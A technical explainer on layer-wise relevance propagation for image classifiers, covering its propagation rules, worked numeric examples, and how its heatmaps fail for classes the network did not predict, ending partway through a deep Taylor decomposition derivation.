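# Explaining the classes a neural network did not predict: relevance propagation and its failures

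## Class scores, heatmaps and the question about other classes

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods for explaining what a neural network computed for one particular input. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They argued that a yes-or-no answer is sometimes of little use to a person who needs to know where in the image something is, or how it is structured. LRP takes the score that a network gives to a class and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. People mostly run it on the class that the network predicted, but the network computes a score for every class on its list, and LRP can start from any of them. The value of the result is much less settled when LRP starts from a class that the network did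 not predict.

### What an image classifier computes

An image classifier turns a grid of pixel values into a list of numbers, one for each class. Most of the early work on LRP used convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard benchmark has 1,000 classes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a typical network of that period, trained on 1.2 million images. It had five convolutional layers followed by dense layers, the last with 1,000 neurons.

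Each neuron does something simple. It multiplies the activations it receives by its weights, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. In the networks that matter here this function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero:

$$a_k = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in the layer below, $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$, and $b_k$ is the bias.

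The layers differ in how they connect these neurons. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives input from only a small patch, and the same weights apply at every position, so a detector for vertical edges works anywhere in the image. Pooling layers then shrink the grid. Max-pooling, the common kind, keeps the largest activation in each small neighbourhood and drops the rest. Summarising earlier experiments, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) write in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* that neurons in the lower layers respond to edges and colours, and neurons further up respond to objects and body parts. In many of these networks the top layers are dense, which means that every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer.

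The last dense layer has one neuron per class and no ReLU. Its output for class $c$ is the class score $S_c$, also called the logit. The scores for "zebra" and "elephant" are therefore two weighted sums of the same activations, and the two classes share every layer below the last.

A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_{k} \exp(S_k)}$$

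Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 12 for zebra, 9 for elephant and far less for anything else. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 95% for zebra and 5% for elephant. Zebra is the predicted class because it has the highest score. Every other class is a non-predicted class, whether it is a close runner-up or has almost no probability.

It matters whether one explains the score or the probability. If the zebra score in this example drops from 12 to 7 and the elephant score stays at 9, the probability of elephant jumps from 5% to 88%, although the network has found no more elephant than before. Simonyan and colleagues used scores when they generated images to represent a class, because an optimiser can raise a class's probability merely by lowering the scores of other classes. LRP normally starts from the score as well, but using scores can make a heatmap less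 specific to its class. *Score-CAM* (2019) describes a method that builds a heatmap as a weighted mix of the network's internal activation maps. For an image that the network classified as a dog, it reports that the map for "cat" covered both animals when the weights came from the raw scores, and separated the two well when the weights were taken after softmax. That is one picture and a different kind of method from LRP, but it might happen because a probability, unlike a score, already compares the classes.

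### Two things a heatmap can mean

An attribution method assigns every input feature a number for its part in the network's output. For images, the features are pixels, and the numbers are usually drawn as a second image called a heatmap. In LRP the numbers are called relevances. Bach and colleagues defined positive relevance as evidence that the structure in question is present, and negative relevance as evidence against it. A pixel has three colour channels, so its value is normally the sum of three relevances. Not every published heatmap shows the negative values. In *LibraGrad*, for example, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) set them to zero before drawing because they were interested in positive contributions, so their heatmaps don't show the evidence against a class.

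Two heatmaps of the same image and class can look alike but measure different things. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the class score. A common version squares the partial derivative of the score $f$ with respect to each feature, $R_i = (\partial f/\partial x_i)^2$. Decomposition divides the score itself among the pixels, so that the relevances add up to $f(x)$. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) uses the example of a car detector, where sensitivity analysis shows what would make the image more or less a car, while decomposition shows what makes it a car.

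For example, the elephant score could be linear, a weighted sum of four features, where $x$ is how much of a feature is in the picture and $w$ is its weight. In this picture, the elephant's trunk is behind a tree. The numbers are invented.

| Feature | Amount $x$ | Weight $w$ | Sensitivity $w^2$ | Contribution $xw$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Grey skin | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Stripes | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
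| Trunk (hidden) | 0 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 31 | 9 |

The contributions add up to the score of 9. The sensitivities add up to 31, which is the squared length of the gradient and doesn't indicate how high the score is. By far the largest sensitivity is for a trunk that isn't visible. The same thing happens with real images. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) compared both kinds of heatmap on a photograph of a scooter and found high sensitivity on the empty street. The street is not evidence for a scooter, but painting a motorbike-like shape onto it would raise the score.

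LRP is a decomposition method. Shares that add up to the score can still explain it badly, as Bach and colleagues pointed out from the start. Their counterexample splits the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the table above, grass would then get about 3.3, grey skin 4.9 and stripes 0.8, which still add up to 9. But the stripes would now count as evidence *for* an elephant instead of against it, so the explanation would be wrong about the very feature somebody would use to tell two animals apart.

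### A zebra, an elephant and the people who would ask

Take a real photograph with both animals in it. The network predicts zebra. What in the image speaks for elephant?

For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the heatmap for the elephant class should ideally highlight the elephant. Zhang and colleagues used this pair of animals in 2016, as did Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. Mehri and colleagues used it in 2024 on vision transformers, a newer architecture that replaces most of the convolutions with attention but can still end in class scores. They chose zebras and elephants because the two occur together in nature and look so different that it is easy to tell when a map only highlights whatever is conspicuous. Another reason was that ImageNet has one class for zebras and only three for elephants, while many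 other animals are spread over dozens of fine-grained classes. Such photographs are rare enough that the team used every suitable one from the training set of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Gu and colleagues found that, on a convolutional network, a common version of LRP drew the same heatmap for both animals.

A doctor may use a classifier that ranks one diagnosis first and another close behind. The second may be the dangerous one, and the doctor would like to know whether its score comes from a lesion or from a scanner artefact, since medical models do pick up such artefacts. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) recommends using explanations to check that a prediction of "healthy" rests on relevant clinical information. Its argument concerns the predicted class, but it applies equally to the second-ranked diagnosis.

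Engineers who debug a confusion between two classes have the same need. The survey *Generalization in Neural Networks* (2022) includes heatmaps for a network's second- and third-ranked classes, made with Grad-CAM, a method that works from the last convolutional layer. For one photograph the network predicted "chow chow", a breed of dog, which the survey attributes to the many city-related elements in the scene. "Lion" ranked second, and its heatmap highlighted the area around the animal's face. The "chow chow" heatmap alone would show that the background had played a part, but not that the network had also found something lion-like in the animal.

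Negative evidence can be just as useful. *Action Classification via Concepts and Attributes* (2016) examines how a classifier of human actions scored a picture of a rider for the wrong label, "feeding a horse". The lower part of the horse got strong positive weights and the rider got negative ones. For "riding a horse", the region with the jockey counted heavily in favour. A person would give much the same reasons for doubting "feeding a horse", since there is a horse but someone is sitting on it.

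An image can also have several correct labels. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to predict about 18,000 tags and made heatmaps of one family photograph for different tags. The evidence for "couple" was the two adults, while the evidence for "father" was mostly the child. A single heatmap for the top tag would not have shown both.

As the father example shows, a heatmap for a class need not match the object that the class names. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) reports maps for "train" that include the tracks, probably because most training photographs of trains have tracks in them. If the network relies on tracks, a faithful explanation has to include them. So when the elephant heatmap extends onto the grass, the method may be at fault or the network may rely on the grass, and the heatmap alone does not show which.

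### Support, contrast and change

The question "Why not elephant?" is ambiguous, and much confusion in this area comes from using a method built for one reading to answer another.

To find what supports elephant, one explains the score $S_{\text{elephant}}$ on its own. Elephant is then the target class, the class whose score one explains, whether or not the network predicted it. In the invented example, grey skin (6) and grass (4) support elephant, while the stripes count slightly against it (−1).

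One may also want to know why the network ranked zebra above elephant. A contrastive explanation answers this by breaking down the difference between the two scores. Suppose grass also contributes 4 to the zebra score, stripes contribute 9 and grey skin contributes −1, for a total of 12. Subtracting the elephant contributions splits zebra's lead of 3 points into 10 for the stripes, −7 for the grey skin and 0 for the grass. Grass therefore doesn't explain why elephant lost, even though it provided a large part of the support for elephant.

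Softmax gives the difference a special standing, because the ratio of two probabilities depends on nothing else:

$$\log\frac{P_A}{P_B} = S_A - S_B$$

Adding 100 to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a single score of 9 means little without the others. Bach and colleagues set up their framework for a classifier with one output, where the sign gives the decision and zero marks the greatest uncertainty. Zero has no such role when a softmax is applied to a thousand scores. One can still ask what a score of 9 consists of, but the answer does not by itself explain the decision.

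How far the two answers differ depends on the classes. Rieger, Chormai and colleagues, in *Structuring Neural Networks for More Explainable Predictions*, describe a picture of flared trousers whose outline resembles a dress. They would expect a heatmap for "trousers" to concentrate on the gap between the legs and one for "dress" on the flared outline. But they also accept that evidence for some classes comes from the same pixels, since related classes share low-level features. *Summit* (2019), a tool for visualising what a network has learned about whole classes, gives the example of black bears and brown bears, which share many features in the earlier layers and diverge towards the output. Nearly equal heatmaps for the two bears could therefore correctly show the support for each class and still be useless to someone who wants to know why the network predicted "black bear". Shared features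 would be a much weaker justification for nearly equal heatmaps for a zebra and an elephant.

The remaining reading is what would have to change for elephant to win. This is a counterfactual question, and its answer is a different image. In the example, weakening the stripes by a little more than 30% would be enough. The elephant could also step out from behind the tree. If trunks play no part in the zebra score, a trunk at strength 0.7 adds 3.5 points to elephant and reverses the result. The trunk's contribution was exactly zero, so neither the support for elephant nor the contrast with zebra would have revealed it. Sensitivity does identify it, but a derivative describes only very small changes and can be a poor guide to larger ones in a deep network. Samek and colleagues suggest in their 2020 review that an explanation of a poor predicted outcome could hint at what to do about it, such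 as a possible therapy, but it should be treated as little more than a hint. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attribution from counterfactual explanation and from causal analysis, the study of how the output would respond to an outside intervention on a feature. They regard confusing attribution with causal effects as a major source of misreading where the stakes are high.

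This report covers support (what in an image is evidence for a class that the network did not predict) and contrast (why the predicted class scored higher). It does not cover counterfactual explanation, which has its own methods.

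## How relevance is passed backwards from a chosen class

LRP starts with one ordinary forward pass of the image through the network, during which the software stores every neuron's activation. The user then picks a target class, places a starting relevance on the output neurons, and runs the backward pass.

### Starting relevance and conservation

In the standard procedure, the output neuron of the target class $c$ gets the class score and all the other output neurons get zero:

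$$R_k = \begin{cases} S_c & \text{if } k = c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

LRP starts from the score of the chosen class alone. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016), which applies LRP to text classifiers, describes this as explaining the class in isolation from the others. When the network has made a mistake, Samek, Arras and colleagues suggest starting from the correct label in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. In language models, LRP starts from the score of a word that the model might produce next, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*.

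For the photograph that scores 12 for zebra and 9 for elephant, the zebra pass distributes 12 and the elephant pass distributes 9, using the same stored activations. Under all the rules described below, the fraction of a neuron's relevance that goes to each of its inputs depends only on activations and weights, not on the target class. The two passes therefore apply the same fractions below the last layer, and any difference between the two heatmaps must come from the single step from the output neuron to the last hidden layer.

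Bach and colleagues describe the redistribution as a set of messages. A neuron $k$ sends a message $R_{j \leftarrow k}$ to each neuron $j$ that provided its input. The messages that leave a neuron must add up to its relevance, and a neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages that arrive:

$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k}$$

Together these two conditions guarantee conservation, meaning that the relevance in every layer sums to $S_c$. They don't determine how large each message should be, so Bach and colleagues presented LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms could satisfy. The rules people use today set the message sizes in different ways.

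### The propagation rules

Write $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ for the contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$, and $z_k = \sum_j z_{jk} + b_k$ for the total that neuron $k$ computes before its ReLU. The basic rule, LRP-0, shares relevance in proportion to the contributions, with their signs:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k}\, R_k$$

If two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a neuron whose relevance is 4, they receive relevances of 6 and −2. If the neuron's relevance is −4 because it is evidence against the target class, they receive −6 and 2. An input that suppresses evidence against the class therefore receives positive relevance, as it should.

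LRP passes relevance through the ReLU unchanged. A neuron that the ReLU has set to zero contributes nothing to the layer above, so it has no relevance to pass on.

Biases are harder to handle because no pixel is responsible for them. With the bias in the denominator, the inputs of neuron $k$ together get $R_k(1 - b_k/z_k)$ and the bias absorbs the rest. When the bias is negative, the inputs get more than $R_k$. Bach and colleagues mention that one can spread the bias's share over the inputs. Zennit's *Getting started*, the introduction to a software library for LRP, describes an option that leaves biases out of the calculation. Leaving them out restores conservation but can distort the result. Suppose a neuron has one active input, which contributes −1, and a bias of 3. The input lowered the neuron's activation, and with the bias in the denominator it gets −½ of the relevance. Without the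 bias it gets all of the relevance, with a positive sign. In practice conservation is therefore usually approximate. Arras and colleagues point out that the relevances add up exactly to the score only if one sets every bias in the model to zero, and that this is a convenient way to test an implementation.

LRP-0 also has a numerical problem. If the contributions to a neuron are 100 and −99.9, their sum is 0.1, and the inputs get 1,000 times and −999 times the neuron's relevance. LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent this:

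$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k$$

The constant ε absorbs some relevance, especially where the contributions are weak or cancel each other out. As ε becomes very large, it absorbs all the relevance. ε has no standard value, and Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) used both 0.01 and 100 in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*.

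The other common rules treat positive and negative contributions differently. In the formulas below, a superscript + keeps only positive values, a superscript − keeps only negative ones, and the sums in the denominators include the bias as if it were one more contribution. LRP-γ, which Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019) cover in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, strengthens the positive weights by a factor of $1 + \gamma$:

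$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} (w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)}\, R_k$$

LRP-αβ shares relevance among the positive and the negative contributions separately:

$$R_j = \sum_k \left( \alpha \frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^-} \right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Older papers, including the original one, write the condition as $\alpha + \beta = 1$ and give β a negative value. Under this rule, the negative contributions get $-\beta R_k$ in total, no matter how small they are. With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron with contributions of 10 and −0.01 passes $2R_k$ to the first input and $-R_k$ to the second.

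With α = 1 and β = 0 the negative part disappears, which leaves the z+ rule:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^+}\, R_k$$

LRP-γ approaches the same rule as γ grows, which also follows from a Taylor expansion. All the rule's fractions lie between 0 and 1, so relevance values cannot become arbitrarily large. But an input that opposed a neuron now gets zero relevance, the same as an input that had no effect on it.

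Pooling layers fit into the same scheme. For max-pooling, the usual rule is winner-take-all, which gives all the relevance to the neuron with the largest activation because the layer passed on only that activation. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal positive weights, so the ordinary rules apply. Samek and colleagues merge batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, into the neighbouring layer before running LRP.

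### Why LRP-0 equals gradient times input

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 turns out to compute something much older and simpler. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) give the argument in *Not Just A Black Box*. Follow the relevance that travels from the output neuron of class $c$ through one active hidden neuron $j$ to input $i$:

$$\frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j} \cdot \frac{a_j w_{jc}}{S_c} \cdot S_c = x_i\, w_{ij}\, w_{jc}$$

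The class score cancels because it is also the starting relevance. The hidden neuron's activation cancels because an active ReLU leaves its input unchanged, so $a_j = z_j$. What remains is the input times the weights along the path. An inactive neuron contributes nothing, and its gradient is zero too. Adding up all the paths gives

$$R_i = x_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

The same cancellation happens at every further layer. Max-pooling doesn't interfere, since the gradient also flows only through the largest activation.

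In a network without biases, doubling all the pixel values of an image doubles every class score. Because of this, the products $x_i\, \partial S_c / \partial x_i$ add up to exactly $S_c$, so gradient times input fully decomposes the score. It also agrees with LRP-0 at every pixel. With biases, the two methods still agree as long as LRP-0 keeps the biases in its denominators, but the products then add up to $S_c$ minus the biases' share.

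*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that LRP-ε always equals the input times a modified gradient, which replaces each nonlinearity's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, this ratio is 1 or 0, the same as the slope, but the two differ for the smoother activation functions in language models. LXT, a software library for transformers, therefore substitutes the ratio for the slope and otherwise uses ordinary backpropagation, as its *How does the Input*Gradient Framework work?* explains.

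The equivalence does not extend to the z+ rule. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small ReLU network to forecast Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations, and compared attribution methods on 500 of its states. Gradient times input had a correlation of 0.95 with both LRP-ε and LRP-γ, but only 0.68 with LRP-α1β0, which is the z+ rule. They had used α1β0 in just one layer and LRP-ε in all the others, so one layer of the z+ rule was enough to produce the difference.

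The equivalence seems useful for explaining a non-predicted class, because a ReLU network's gradient for elephant generally differs from its gradient for zebra, and LRP-0 inherits that difference. But gradients in deep networks are noisy. Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-0 only for the topmost layers, LRP-ε for dense layers and α1β0 for convolutional ones. The rules that make a heatmap smooth enough to read are largely those that favour positive contributions, which also has a drawback.

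### Two classes and a shared feature

The drawback appears even in a network small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose the last hidden layer has three neurons with activations (4, 1, 1), and the first stands for a feature that both classes share, such as fur. The weights are (1, 2, −2) for class A and (1, −2, 1) for class B, with no biases. The neurons then contribute 4, 2 and −2 to class A, for a score of 4, and 4, −2 and 1 to class B, for a score of 3.

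Under LRP-0, these contributions are the relevances. The z+ rule discards the −2 from class A and divides the score of 4 between the remaining contributions in the ratio 4:2. For class B, it divides the score of 3 in the ratio 4:1. The table adds two other rules and gives the cosine similarity of the two explanations for each rule. The similarity is 1 when the two lists are proportional, 0 when they have nothing in common, and negative when they mostly disagree in sign.

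| Rule | Class A (score 4) | Class B (score 3) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | (5.33, 2.67, −4) | (4.8, −3, 1.2) | 0.31 |
| LRP-0 | (4, 2, −2) | (4, −2, 1) | 0.45 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (3.2, 1.6, −0.8) | (3, −0.75, 0.75) | 0.67 |
| z+ | (2.67, 1.33, 0) | (2.4, 0, 0.6) | 0.87 |

All four rules conserve relevance. Every row adds up to 4 for class A and 3 for class B, so conservation does not prevent failures here. In this single layer, LRP-ε would multiply each LRP-0 explanation by a constant and leave the similarity at 0.45.

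The two classes differ because the second neuron supports A and opposes B, while the third does the reverse. LRP-0 shows both the support and the opposition, but the z+ rule shows only the support. As a result, the shared feature now accounts for two thirds of the explanation for A and four fifths of the explanation for B, even though, like the grass in the zebra and elephant example, it has no influence on which class wins. Dropping negative evidence has therefore made the two explanations alike after one layer, before the backward pass reaches any of the layers where it applies the same fractions to both classes.

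Raising γ from zero steadily increases the similarity from 0.45 towards 0.87. The α2β1 rule lowers the similarity because it exaggerates the negative evidence, and it does this even when there is hardly any, as the example with 10 and −0.01 showed.

These numbers are invented, and the gap could be smaller or larger with other weights, but early experiments on real digits show how much the negative half can matter. Bach and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons each on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and used LRP-0 to explain both right and wrong classes. When they explained the class "9" for an image of a "4", the open top got negative relevance, because a nine would have a stroke there. For an image of a "3", the middle stroke supported both "3" and "8", while the missing connections on the left counted in favour of "3" and against "8".

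They then tested whether the negative relevance was meaningful. They computed heatmaps for "8" on about a thousand images of threes and inverted pixels from white to black or black to white, starting with those with the most negative relevance. After enough inversions, the network classified the threes as eights. The same procedure worked less well for turning fours into nines. The score for "9" rose moderately, but the images became noisy blobs on a stem. This test would be impossible with the z+ rule for a class with a positive score, because the heatmap would contain no negative pixels.

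### When the target's score is near zero or negative

Both classes in the example have scores well above zero. A predicted class usually does, but an unlikely class often has a score near or below zero, so the backward pass has very little relevance to distribute, or a negative amount.

Early descriptions of LRP contain little about negative scores. In 2015, for example, Samek and colleagues defined the classifier as a function with only positive values. Bach and colleagues, however, found a negative score when they explained the class "6" for a handwritten "2". The lower part of the digit got strongly positive relevance, but the negative relevance of the upper arc, which a six does not have, outweighed it, so the total was negative. This explanation is sensible. It came from LRP-0, which gets the signs right whatever the score is, because the score cancels.

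The other rules lack this property. Suppose the activations are still (4, 1, 1) and there are two more unlikely classes, C and D, whose weights differ only slightly. In both, the first feature opposes the class and the other two support it.

| | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (−0.725, 2, 1) | (−1, 2, 1) |
| Class score | 0.1 | −1 |
| LRP-0 | (−2.9, 2, 1) | (−4, 2, 1) |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (−0.09, 0.13, 0.06) | (2, −2, −1) |
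| z+ | (0, 0.07, 0.03) | (0, −0.67, −0.33) |
| z+, divided by largest absolute value | (0, 1, 0.5) | (0, −1, −0.5) |

LRP-0 gives similar explanations for two similar classes. The z+ rule gives negative relevance to the features that support class D and zero relevance to the feature that opposes it. LRP-γ reverses every sign for class D because it strengthens the positive weights, which makes the denominator positive while the relevance being distributed is still negative.

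*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) reports the same failure in a trained convolutional network. The network had to decide whether square or circular frames covered more of an image. In one image the circles covered 342 pixels and the squares 255, and the network correctly predicted circles. The researchers explained the rejected class, "squares", which had a negative score. A good explanation would give positive relevance to the squares and negative relevance to the circles. LRP-0 separated the two, with some noise. LRP-α1β0 gave negative relevance to all the frames, because it multiplies relevance by fractions that are never negative, so the sign of the class score carries through every layer down to the pixels. Deep Taylor decomposition returned nothing, because its derivation only covers positive outputs. *Neural Network Attribution Methods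 for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) found the same α1β0 failure in a network that predicts a quantity instead of a class. For a prediction of −0.1383, no input got positive relevance under α1β0, although several had raised the value.

Scaling heatmaps for display makes these problems hard to notice. To use the full range of colours, Bach and colleagues divided some of their heatmaps by the largest absolute value, and the 2022 experiment with the frames used this scaling for every heatmap. After scaling, the largest value in the z+ heatmap for class C is 1, so it looks as vivid as the heatmap for a class with a score of 40, although the rule had only 0.1 to distribute. Strong colours in a heatmap for an unlikely class therefore do not indicate strong evidence. Printing the class score next to each heatmap would help, as would using a common colour scale for all target classes, though the z+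 heatmap for class C would then be almost blank.

A score near zero also magnifies the effect of ε. For class C, setting ε to 0.1 doubles the denominator and removes half the relevance, whereas for class A it removes about 2%. Bach and colleagues left the stabiliser out of their digit experiments because relevance was lost, particularly when they explained a digit as a class it did not belong to.

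Programs differ in the value they start from. LXT starts from the class score, while the LRP example in Zennit's *Using Attributors* starts from a 1 on the target class, although users can supply a function of the output instead. Starting from 1 changes only the scale of the heatmap when the class score is positive. For class D, it turns the z+ explanation into (0, 0.67, 0.33), which at least marks the right features as support. But it turns the LRP-0 explanation into (4, −2, −1), with all the signs wrong, because the score no longer cancels. Two papers that both report "LRP for class D" could therefore show opposite heatmaps even if the code for both is correct.

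In a softmax classifier, a negative score does not necessarily mean that the network found more evidence against the class than for it. Adding a bias of 2 to every output neuron leaves all the probabilities unchanged but raises the score of class D from −1 to 1. The z+ explanation of D then changes from (0, −0.67, −0.33) to (0, 0.4, 0.2), with the bias absorbing the remaining 0.4, while the LRP-0 explanation is still (−4, 2, 1).

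Even LRP-0 heatmaps can change when the amount added to every class score depends on the image. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that adding the same function of the input to all class scores can change their gradients arbitrarily without affecting the training loss. This affects LRP-0 because in a ReLU network it equals the gradient times the input. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem with an altered network in which every class score depends heavily on one corner of the last pooling layer. The probabilities stayed the same, but the heatmaps based on the scores were badly distorted. The demonstration mainly used gradient-based methods, but the paper argues that LRP has the same problem.

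That network was deliberately tampered with, and ordinary training may well produce nothing so extreme, though it does not rule it out. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that training a softmax classifier does not require any shift common to all its scores to depend systematically on the image's content. It also reports that, in a classifier trained to withstand adversarial changes, changing an image's brightness was enough to shift the scores. An incidental property such as lighting may therefore determine whether an unlikely class scores just above or just below zero, and hence whether its z+ heatmap is entirely positive or entirely negative.

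## How Taylor expansion yields the rules, and what it assumes

The z+ rule discards evidence that LRP-0 keeps, so using it needs a justification beyond the look of its heatmaps. Bach and colleagues had chosen among their rules mostly by experience. Later the same year, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) derived the z+ rule from a Taylor expansion in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. Others have since cited this derivation as a reason to trust LRP, but it depends on several assumptions that are harder to satisfy for a class the network did not predict.

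### Expanding the whole class score

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value and slopes at one chosen point. To explain a score $f(x)$, one picks a second input $\tilde{x}$ whose score is zero, called a root point, and writes

$$f(x) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) + \varepsilon$$

Each term of the sum is the relevance of one pixel. It is the difference between the image and the root point at that pixel, multiplied by the slope of the score with respect to that pixel, taken at the root point. The remainder $\varepsilon$ collects the higher-order terms, most of which involve several pixels at once, so it is unclear how to divide them among the pixels.

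The explanation depends on the root point. Montavon and colleagues illustrate a good one with an imaginary building detector, for which the root point is the input photograph with the building blurred. Only the building differs between the two images, so the trees and the sky get no relevance. In general, they look for the root nearest to the original image. If the function is smooth, this choice also guarantees that no pixel gets negative relevance.

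For a deep network, finding the nearest root takes a slow search that may fail. Even if the search succeeds, the image it finds can look the same as the original, because tiny, meaningless changes to the pixels can greatly alter the network's output. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) describes a more general problem. A ReLU network is linear in pieces, called linear regions, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with depth. The expansion is exact if the root point lies in the same region as the image, but in another region the slopes may be completely different and the error has no bound.

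A network without biases has a root that avoids this problem, because scaling the image towards all zeros takes every class score to zero without leaving the linear region. But the expansion then gives gradient times input, which is the same as LRP-0 and just as noisy.

Montavon and colleagues tried the nearest-root method on a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons. Each input showed two handwritten digits side by side, and the network learned to output 100 if either was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The root was the nearest image whose output was less than a tenth of the original. The heatmaps mostly marked the right digit, but much of the relevance was lost. Adding a second hidden layer also made the heatmaps noisy and incomplete.

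### One small expansion per neuron

Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) never expands the whole function. It treats the relevance of each neuron as a function of the activations one layer below and expands that instead. In the simplest case, the neuron's relevance equals its activation:

$$R_k = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big)$$

If this is zero, there is nothing to distribute. If it is positive, one can start from the actual activations and move in a straight line, with direction $v$, until the neuron's output reaches zero. The function is linear all the way, so there are no higher-order terms. The root point is

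$$\tilde{a}_j = a_j - t\,v_j, \qquad t = \frac{R_k}{\sum_{j'} v_{j'} w_{j'k}}$$

The slope with respect to input $j$ is $w_{jk}$, so the input's share is $w_{jk}(a_j - \tilde{a}_j)$, or

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{v_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} v_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

Only the direction is left to choose. ReLU activations are never negative, so the root point should not contain negative values either. DTD therefore shrinks the inputs that support the neuron, each in proportion to its activation, and leaves the others unchanged. This means $v_j = a_j$ where $w_{jk}$ is positive, and $v_j = 0$ elsewhere. Then $v_j w_{jk}$ equals $z_{jk}^+$, and the formula becomes the z+ rule. The path must reach a root as long as the bias is not positive, because only negative contributions remain once the supporting inputs reach zero.

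The table compares three directions to show the effect of this choice, using the network with three hidden neurons from the previous section. The network's activations were (4, 1, 1), and class A had weights (1, 2, −2) and a score of 4.

| On the way to the root | Root point | Relevance | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only supporting inputs shrink | (1.33, 0.33, 1) | (2.67, 1.33, 0) | z+ |
| All inputs shrink | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 2, −2) | LRP-0 |
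| Inputs take the shortest path | (3.56, 0.11, 1.89) | (0.44, 1.78, 1.78) | w² |

All three are exact expansions of the same neuron and conserve the score. The third input opposes class A. Under the z+ rule, it has the same value at the root as in the image, so it gets no relevance. The choice of root therefore removes the negative evidence before any approximation is made. The w² rule, which DTD proposes for inputs that can take any value, uses a root where the third input is stronger than in the image. It credits the input with 1.78 for that difference, even though the input opposes class A.

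Pixels need a rule of their own because they have fixed limits and can be negative after the usual preprocessing. Let $l_i \le 0$ and $h_i \ge 0$ be the lowest and highest values that pixel $i$ can take. DTD moves pixels with positive weights towards $l_i$ and pixels with negative weights towards $h_i$, which gives the zB rule for the first layer:

$$m_{ij} = (x_i - l_i)\,w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\,w_{ij}^-, \qquad R_i = \sum_j \frac{m_{ij}}{\sum_p m_{pj}}\, R_j$$

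Here $m_{ij}$ is the amount that neuron $j$ would lose if pixel $i$ moved to its limit, and it is never negative. In the digit experiments, black was −0.5 and white was 1.5. A black pixel with a weight of −1 therefore counts as 2 in favour of the neuron, because turning it white would lower the neuron's input by 2. This means the absence of ink can count as evidence for the neuron, but never as evidence against it.

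On the pairs of digits, the zB heatmaps covered all of the right digit and conserved relevance exactly. But the network had only one output, so the experiment could not test whether heatmaps differ between classes.

### Repeating the step in deeper layers

In a deep network, a hidden neuron's relevance also depends on what the layers above do with its activation. DTD assumes that it has the form $R_k = a_k c_k$, where $c_k$ is positive and roughly constant. Multiplying the neuron's weights and bias by $c_k$ then produces an imaginary ReLU neuron whose output is the relevance. The factor cancels in the fractions, so the same z+ rule applies. The relevances one layer down have the same form again:

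$$R_j = a_j c_j, \qquad c_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+}\, R_k$$

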